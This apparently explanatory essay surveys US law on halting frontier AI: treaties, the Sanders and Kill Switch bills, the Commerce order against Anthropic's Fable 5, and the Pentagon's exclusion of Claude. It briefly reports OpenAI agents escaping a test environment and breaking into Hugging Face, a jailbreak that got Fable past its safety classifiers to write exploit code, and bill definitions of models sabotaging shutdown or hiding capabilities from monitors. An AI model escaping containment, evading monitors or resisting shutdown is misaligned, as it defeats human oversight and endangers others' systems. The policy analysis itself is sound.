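# Shutting down AI companies and prosecuting their executives: the law, the ethics and the precedents

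## What a halt to frontier AI would mean and who asks for it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. To train a model, a company runs a very large number of specialised chips for months to set the billions of numerical weights that determine how the model behaves. The company then tests the model, releases it and runs it for customers in data centres.

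Campaigners have asked governments to halt frontier AI development since at least 2023. The demand reached Congress and the courts in 2026, after OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Some who want a halt also want the people in charge of the development imprisoned. A halt (any stop that the law compels) and a prosecution are separate legal acts with different requirements, and the phrase "shut them down" is also ambiguous.

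### What would keep running

A hypothetical company, Northfield, sells access to a model, N4, to millions of subscribers. A stronger model, N5, has finished training and is in internal testing. N6 is halfway through training in a rented data centre.

A ban on training would stop only Northfield's N6. Subscribers would keep access to N4, the company could still release N5 next month, and its researchers could keep looking for cheaper ways to train models unless the ban also covered research.

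A ban on release keeps N5 inside the company but lets the company go on selling N4 and training N6. Staff can still use N5 to write code for N6, and a model can do damage outside the company while it is being tested. The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face were in testing at the time, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), so a ban on release alone would not have prevented that.

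An order to switch off N4 cuts off subscribers at once, but the weights survive and N6 may still be training. Such an order is a shutdown order when it comes from the executive branch. The US government issued one in June 2026 against Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Liron Shapira, a podcast host who volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI US, thought officials had handled it "like a clown show", but in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable* he welcomed it as proof that a government can stop a model.

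Dissolution, which sounds the most drastic of the four, ends the company's legal existence and distributes its assets. Its effect on the technology is the hardest to predict because those assets include the model weights. A buyer could put N4 back on sale and resume training N6, and Northfield's engineers could join a rival. A legislature that wants to eliminate the models as well as the firm has to state that in the law.

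### Who wants which halt

The broadest demand comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an artificial superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at every mental task) would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. Yudkowsky said in a newspaper interview that he wants "an effective international treaty shutting A.I. down", as quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

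MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the training of new models but leave existing ones in service. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would prohibit training an equivalent model in the same way. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-grade AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a near-total stop to AI research and development that would still allow monitored chips to run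 systems such as ChatGPT. Soares repeated the distinction in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems while work on cancer research and safer self-driving cars continues.

MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which the treaty monitors anything. The draft also assumes that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous to run, a weakness that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Once such a model exists, governments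 must control its use as well as ban training. The intrusion into Hugging Face came eight months after they wrote the draft. It was not a catastrophe, but it was carried out by models that already existed, which makes the assumption less comfortable.

PauseAI US also seeks a treaty but claims less for its policy. Its founder, Holly Elmore, says in Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* that a pause only means not making the problem worse before there is a plan, and that it leaves open what should follow. She is also one of the few prominent campaigners to argue for punishment as well as a halt. The episode notes mention "her case for sending AI lab employees to jail", and the notes to an earlier conversation, Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, link to one of her posts under the label "The AI Nuremberg trials".

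In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in early September 2026 and set it out in full on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release it. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) adds that violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and that a company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. The surrender requirement addresses the problem of Northfield's weights. The sponsors call losing the charter, and the dissolution that follows, a "corporate death penalty", but reserve it for companies that break the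 ban. For other companies, the bill stops training and release but leaves current products alone. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said. Two other bills from the summer would give the government ways to intervene without ordering a halt now. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their strongest models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk.

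The plaintiffs now in court ask for less than MIRI does. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued five companies in San Francisco for an injunction, a court order that penalties for contempt enforce. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that it would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their own current best. Under such an order, Northfield could keep selling N4 and even train a smaller model. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a motion that was still pending in mid-November according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They mainly allege that ChatGPT harms young users, which the courts have yet to decide. *OpenAI faces yet another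 legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) lists among their demands a bar on models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

The common position inside the laboratories is to slow down. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk have all backed an industry-wide slowdown, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies have signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. None of the three chief executives has proposed closing his company. Some staff go further than their employers. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders bill. Evan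 Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent but calls the risk from present models low. If he is right on both counts, there is a strong case for stopping N6 but only a weak one for switching off N4.

President Trump opposes a general halt. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the UN General Assembly in September, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, such as an executive order of 2 June 2026 that asks developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before wider release. His main reason is competition with China. MIRI accepts much of this premise. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in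 about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Unlike Trump, MIRI concludes that everyone must stop. The estimates also pose a problem for the lawsuits, since no American judge can stop a laboratory in China.

### What the public says it wants

Polls show firm support for slowing AI development and much less for stopping it outright. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked US adults on 24–28 September 2026 about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64 per cent answered "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54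 per cent of Republicans chose "too fast". People who gave that answer could still oppose every proposed halt.

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few respondents wanted AI stopped completely. Most wanted it slowed, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China does, and it is hard to do both.

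Campaigners like to cite a higher figure. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders bill shortly after its announcement, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* puts support at 68 per cent and opposition at 25 per cent, with 63 per cent of Republicans in favour. The proposal combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the poll does not measure support for the pause alone. Preventing superintelligence was already popular in September 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that 63 per cent of voters said regulation should actively aim to prevent it. Because superintelligence does not yet exist, respondents would lose nothing today if it were banned. None of these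 figures measures support for switching off N4, which would take away a service from its subscribers.

### Civil and criminal cases, state and federal power

All of the lawsuits above are civil. In an American civil case, the claimant normally has to show that its version of the facts is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. A claimant who wins may get money, an injunction or both. Anyone who has suffered a legal injury of their own can sue, which is why the four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, as Boston 25 News reports. State attorneys general and some federal agencies can sue on behalf of the public. Lina Khan, a former chair of one such agency, the Federal Trade Commission, says existing law already reaches AI companies and their executives, according to IBTimes UK's *AI CEOs Can Already Face Legal Liability for Dangerous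 or 'Unvetted' Systems* (2026).

The government brings criminal cases. A nonprofit can give evidence to a prosecutor but cannot charge anyone. The prosecutor must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, a far heavier burden than in a civil case, because a conviction can deprive a person of their liberty. The elements usually include a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, or mens rea, such as intent or knowledge. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that, with certain exceptions, criminal law does not punish conduct that was merely accidental.

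Criminal and civil cases can run at the same time. Hindustan Times reports that Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after officials read exchanges between ChatGPT and the suspect in a fatal shooting at Florida State University. The state then filed its civil suit against the company and Altman in June. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting. Naming Altman as a defendant in the civil suit does not accuse him of a crime.

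Power over AI companies is also divided between the states and the federal government. States have general authority to protect health and safety and can enforce their own consumer and criminal laws. Congress can legislate only under powers the Constitution grants it, the broadest of which is the power over interstate commerce, but valid federal statutes override conflicting state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Executive orders bind federal agencies but do not by themselves repeal state consumer laws, so states continue to sue. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so MIRI's halt, which requires one, has to go through the federal government.

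### Stopping a harm and punishing one

A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction asks what the defendant is likely to do and whether the law entitles the claimant to have it stopped. A criminal court asks who committed a past act, in what state of mind, and whether it was a crime at the time. For people who fear extinction, punishment would come too late, because no court would be left to hold a trial. The nonprofits' lawyers use this reasoning when they ask for a freeze now, before any mass-casualty event.

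Halting frontier AI and prosecuting executives for past work are more distinct than the prison terms in the Sanders bill make them seem. Those terms are meant to enforce the halt and would apply to people who defied the ban after it became law. To imprison an executive for having built frontier models before any such ban existed, a prosecutor would have to find an existing offence to charge.

A halt to frontier AI would not require anyone to have broken the law. MIRI's treaty would bind careful and careless laboratories alike. Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI's management is noticeably worse than the rest, but he still wants the law to treat every laboratory the same. A conviction would not by itself stop development, because Northfield could pay a fine, replace its jailed chief executive and finish training N6 on schedule. Trump opposes a general halt, but he has claimed that his administration warned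 an executive of a major AI company to prepare for jail. IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* (2026) notes that he gave no name and no details of the alleged conduct or of any investigation.

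## Government orders to switch off or withhold a model

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) notes. Ten days later, his Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that resulted in the company's two newest models going offline worldwide. No federal statute provides for switching off an AI model, so the department used an export law. A president could use several other laws, most of which apply more easily to a model's customers than to its training.

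### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic had released the models, two versions of one system, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards (a jailbreak). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

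*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic describes a narrow jailbreak that found a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but if it is right, the order denied attackers very little.

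The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It told Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. The order did not cover American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours the company disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed in service. A company that already verified its users' nationality could have obeyed the same letter and kept its American customers. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and said that the same standard, applied across the industry, would essentially halt all new releases.

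Anthropic complied and negotiated. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable came back the next day. Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It promised officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help with the testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Some of this continued existing cooperation, but after the 18-day shutdown the administration had firmer promises than its executive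 order had asked of anyone.

Cravath reports that OpenAI limited access to its own new model after talks with the White House, but insisted that such restrictions should not become the long-term default. President Macron of France suggested that Europeans would not buy American models if they feared that the US government might cut off their access.

### How far export law reaches

Commerce had not published its legal basis when Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote about the letter on 15 June. He thought the letter most likely rested on the Export Administration Regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover information as well as goods, and their "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to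 that person's home country. The bureau can also impose a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. It sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and Russia, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

Rozenshtein found this framework plausible on its face, but nobody had used it to control access to an AI model before. Its strength depends on what Commerce claimed to be controlling. The model's weights fit the rules best, because they are themselves technology. But the weights stay on the company's servers and customers never receive them, so a control on weights would apply only to Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to repair the flaw.

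It is less certain that export controls cover a model's dangerous answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that helps someone build such a tool arguably qualifies. The directive, as Anthropic described it, went further and barred foreigners from using the models for any purpose. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use is an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use software on American servers, and in January 2026 the House passed a Remote Access Security Act that would extend the law to them. The government would therefore have to justify a ban on all foreign use as a way to prevent dangerous answers, on the ground that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block them, which was the fact in dispute.

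No court ruled on any of this, and a lawsuit would have been difficult because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review of agency action. A company can still argue that a letter violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it cannot ask a judge to find the decision unreasonable.

An export order is an indirect way to stop training. Commerce could require a licence before any foreign engineer at Northfield worked with N6's weights, which would slow the project badly if many of its researchers are foreigners, but the American staff could carry on. The rules also generally exclude software that its owner has published without restriction, so export law would mostly stop applying to N4's weights if Northfield posted them online for anyone to download. This exclusion makes export law less useful for containing dangerous models.

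### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

When the June letter came, Anthropic was already in court with the government over a different power, the supply-chain-risk designation, which lets a department exclude a supplier whose product could compromise its systems. The Pentagon had used it against Anthropic's Claude models after a dispute over contract terms.

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier company to put models on classified government networks. It had dropped most of its restrictions on national-security use but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), following the dates in the later court opinion, reports that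 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth made a formal finding of supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March his chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products removed from the department's systems within 180 days. Contractors could also no longer use them in Pentagon work.

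Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results. One of them, section 3252 of the armed-forces code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the designation under that section, ruling that a supplier that openly enforces the limits in its contract is not an adversary engaged in sabotage. She also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

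The other statute, section 4713 of the public-contracts code, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" how the product works. The secretary must first find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. An excluded company can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated the product, within the plain meaning of the word, by training Claude to decline certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon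 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It rejected the free-speech claim because it found that the department had acted over the refused contract term. The Pentagon had skipped procedures that the statute requires before an exclusion, but the court held that the error was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" must mean something hostile or deceptive because it appears in a list with sabotage and malice. She also thought the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor whose terms it disliked. National Law Review points out that, under that reading, any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill could count as a supply-chain risk.

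The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by then. Judge Lin's injunction against the other designation remains in force.

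Even if the Pentagon wins outright, this kind of designation governs only what the government buys and what its contractors use on government work. It does not bar Anthropic from selling to the rest of the federal government or to private customers. The company released Fable three months after Hegseth's finding, and the judges noted reports that its valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. The Pentagon also used this power to punish a company for restricting its model, which gives campaigners for a halt another reason not to rely on it.

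### Production controls and emergency powers

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, comes closest to giving the government power over training. The president can use it to promote "the national defense", a phrase that Congress has repeatedly broadened to cover many civilian emergencies. Title I lets him require companies to put certain contracts first and "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to turn this into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to laboratories that meet its conditions, or it could order the other laboratories to prioritize work other than frontier models. Such an order would stop N6.

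In a memo written while President Biden's 2023 AI order was in force, the institute called such a use unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, though officials used the priority power during the Covid-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators made. Before using the Act to control the general market, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence. A company that received an order could ask the Commerce Department for an exception, appeal within the department and then sue. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so an order now would depend on a later extension.

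The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is harder to invoke, because the president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He may then regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that he could make American laboratories pass safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad, or make foreign companies do so before they sell in the United States. The statute exempts "information" and "informational materials", and lawyers do not know whether model weights count as either. The act would let him restrict Northfield's overseas sales and its dealings with foreign investors and foreign cloud customers. It gives him no obvious power over an American company that trains a model with American money on chips it already owns.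 An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end one sooner by joint resolution, which he can veto, and affected companies can sue in federal court.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, in a war or national emergency, close or take over devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress had radio transmitters in mind, but the definition arguably covers most servers and data centres. If so, the president could close them and stop models from being trained or run. The institute says that no president has used the section and doubts that courts would accept it as the basis for a general programme of AI oversight.

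### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill on 23 July to give the government an express power to shut models down. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at American cloud prices. It would bind companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model running, cut off all its users or suspend particular accounts, and they would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". That term has four meanings:

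- conduct by the model that nobody intended and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

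The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that one of these incidents has occurred. The last category is far easier to meet than the first. An AI office assistant that altered its own safety restrictions without permission would seem to qualify even if it harmed nobody. The main restraint is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The bill also asks the department to consider graduated responses, from slowing the model down or disabling a single capability to a full shutdown.

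A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The larger fine would ruin a company near the $500 million threshold, but a much larger one could afford it for some time. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion by June, according to Cravath, or about $129 million a day. For a company of that size, a lawsuit would be the more serious threat, because the department could ask the Attorney General to sue and a judge could then enforce the shutdown through contempt.

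The bill would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "structured testing" and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* pointed this out the day the bill was introduced. The gap may be due to timing, since the sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The sponsors also cited the Fable order, but a jailbreak report that led to no harm does not clearly fit any of the four categories either.

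The actions listed in the bill concern running a model and giving people access to it, which falls short of a halt on AI development. Northfield's N5 and N6 would fall outside the bill. A company under an order would have to preserve its weights, whereas the Sanders bill would have the government destroy them. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Lieu himself says that slowing development is not an option. Critics who like the idea of a switch still doubt how much it can do. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, argues in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that shutting down a rogue agent does not remove any access it has gained to other people's networks. He also points out that American orders don't reach open or foreign copies, and that a shutdown button at every large laboratory would be a valuable target for hackers.

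On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had elected Lieu chair of their caucus eight days earlier, and he wants the bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it does not pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further on this one point. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could act before anyone was hurt, and could stop N6. Obernolte said in September that he hoped a combined AI bill would get a committee hearing in November and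 a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### An order to stop all training

If neither bill passes and a president orders Northfield and all its competitors to stop training, the closest precedent would be the steel seizure of 1952. On 8 April that year, hours before a nationwide steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that the troops in Korea could not do without steel. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised this order.

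Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and lowest when he acts against Congress's will. Truman had acted against its will, because Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power in 1947. A president who stopped AI training would probably fall into the uncertain category, because Congress has not forbidden such an order and a bill stuck in committee is weak evidence of what Congress wants. But the FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently believe the Commerce Secretary lacks this power today, and a company's lawyers would point that out.

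Courts sometimes treat Congress's silence as support for a president's action. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, though no statute expressly authorized it, partly because Congress had long tolerated settlements of that kind. Presidents have no comparable history of stopping private research at home. The president would have a better case if a model were attacking the power grid when the order was given, since courts are reluctant to second-guess a response to an actual attack. That reasoning would support an order against the attacking model for a few days, but hardly an indefinite stop at companies whose models had done nothing.

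His lawyers would therefore look for a statute, and would have to satisfy the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under the doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of an old law. The power to stop an industry in which Anthropic alone was worth $965 billion in June would surely qualify. The allocation power in the Defense Production Act and the radio provision of 1934 are both the kind of old, broad law that the doctrine is meant to limit.

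The Supreme Court's latest ruling on emergency powers makes such orders harder to justify. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Court held six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs, although it allows him to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied partly on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The decision does not affect the Act's express power to prohibit foreign transactions, so a ban on selling N4 abroad would be easier to defend than the tariffs were. A ban on training N6 in Ohio would require a much broader reading of the Act than the tariffs did.

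The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon shows that judges will sometimes read a security law broadly. But in that case Congress had clearly given the secretary a power to exclude suppliers, and the dispute was over its limits. No existing law clearly empowers anyone to stop a company from training a model. The order would most likely fail in court for that reason, before any judge considered the objections about free speech, property and punishment without trial.

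An order of doubtful legality could still work for a while. The government kept the steel mills for almost eight weeks while the courts considered Truman's order, and Anthropic obeyed the Fable letter for 18 days without challenging it in court. A company that depends on federal contracts and chip licences may prefer to comply and bargain. The Defense Production Act also offers a lawful, voluntary route. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, and the Institute for Law & AI lists a pause in the growth of training runs as one thing they could agree to. Such an agreement would let Altman, Amodei and Musk carry out the slowdown they have backed without fear of an antitrust suit, though it would bind only the companies that signed.

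## Revoking a licence or dissolving a company

A government can revoke a licence only where the law requires one, and no American law requires a licence to train a frontier model. The EU and China do not appear to license training either. China comes closest. Since 2023 its companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering most chatbots to the public, which gives officials control over release. Northfield therefore has no licence to train N6 that a government could revoke. Legislators could create one, but until they do, the nearest substitutes are the EU's power to take a model off its market and a lawsuit to dissolve the company.

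### Registration without permission

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers without licensing them or requiring approval before a training run. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and makes developers register with a new office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois also requires outside audits. A developer that breaks California's rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation but keeps the right to train and sell models.

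The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would license the independent organisations that check AI developers' work, but not the developers themselves. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would issue those licences and receive developers' registrations and incident reports. If one of the organisations lost its licence, Northfield could hire another.

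The Trump administration has come closer to licensing AI models than its June executive order allows. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back in June at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank is a progressive critic of Trump, but OpenAI confirmed the request. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models and declined to publish it. A company that officials turn down under this arrangement has no published standard to meet and cannot request a hearing, so a real licence might protect it better.

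### How a nuclear operator loses its licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to run a reactor without a federal licence, now issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Section 186 lets the commission revoke a licence for a false statement in the application, or for a breach of the licence's terms or the commission's rules. The commission can also revoke a licence because of any condition that would have justified refusing it at the outset, so an operator can lose its licence over a newly discovered danger even if it broke no rule.

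The commission's staff first issue a written order setting out the alleged violations or hazards. The operator normally has at least 20 days to answer and demand a hearing before a panel of administrative judges. The commission can review the panel's decision, and the operator can then go to a federal appeals court. If public safety requires it, or the violation was wilful, the staff can make the order effective immediately. The operator may ask the panel to lift it in the meantime, but must show that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

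On 31 March 1987 the commission used its emergency power to order Philadelphia Electric to shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty, though there had been no accident. The commission never revoked the licence, but the utility replaced senior managers and retrained its staff, and the first reactor did not restart until 1989.

A comparable licence for AI would let a regulator suspend N6 because Northfield's test environments leaked, without proving a crime or waiting for an injury. Northfield would then have to convince the regulator that it was fit to resume. The nuclear law also lets the commission take back an operator's nuclear material after revoking its licence, and in extreme cases before any hearing. An AI law could provide for seizing weights too, but they would be harder to account for than fuel rods, because an inspector cannot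 be sure of having found every copy of a file.

### Bills that would require a licence or impose a ban

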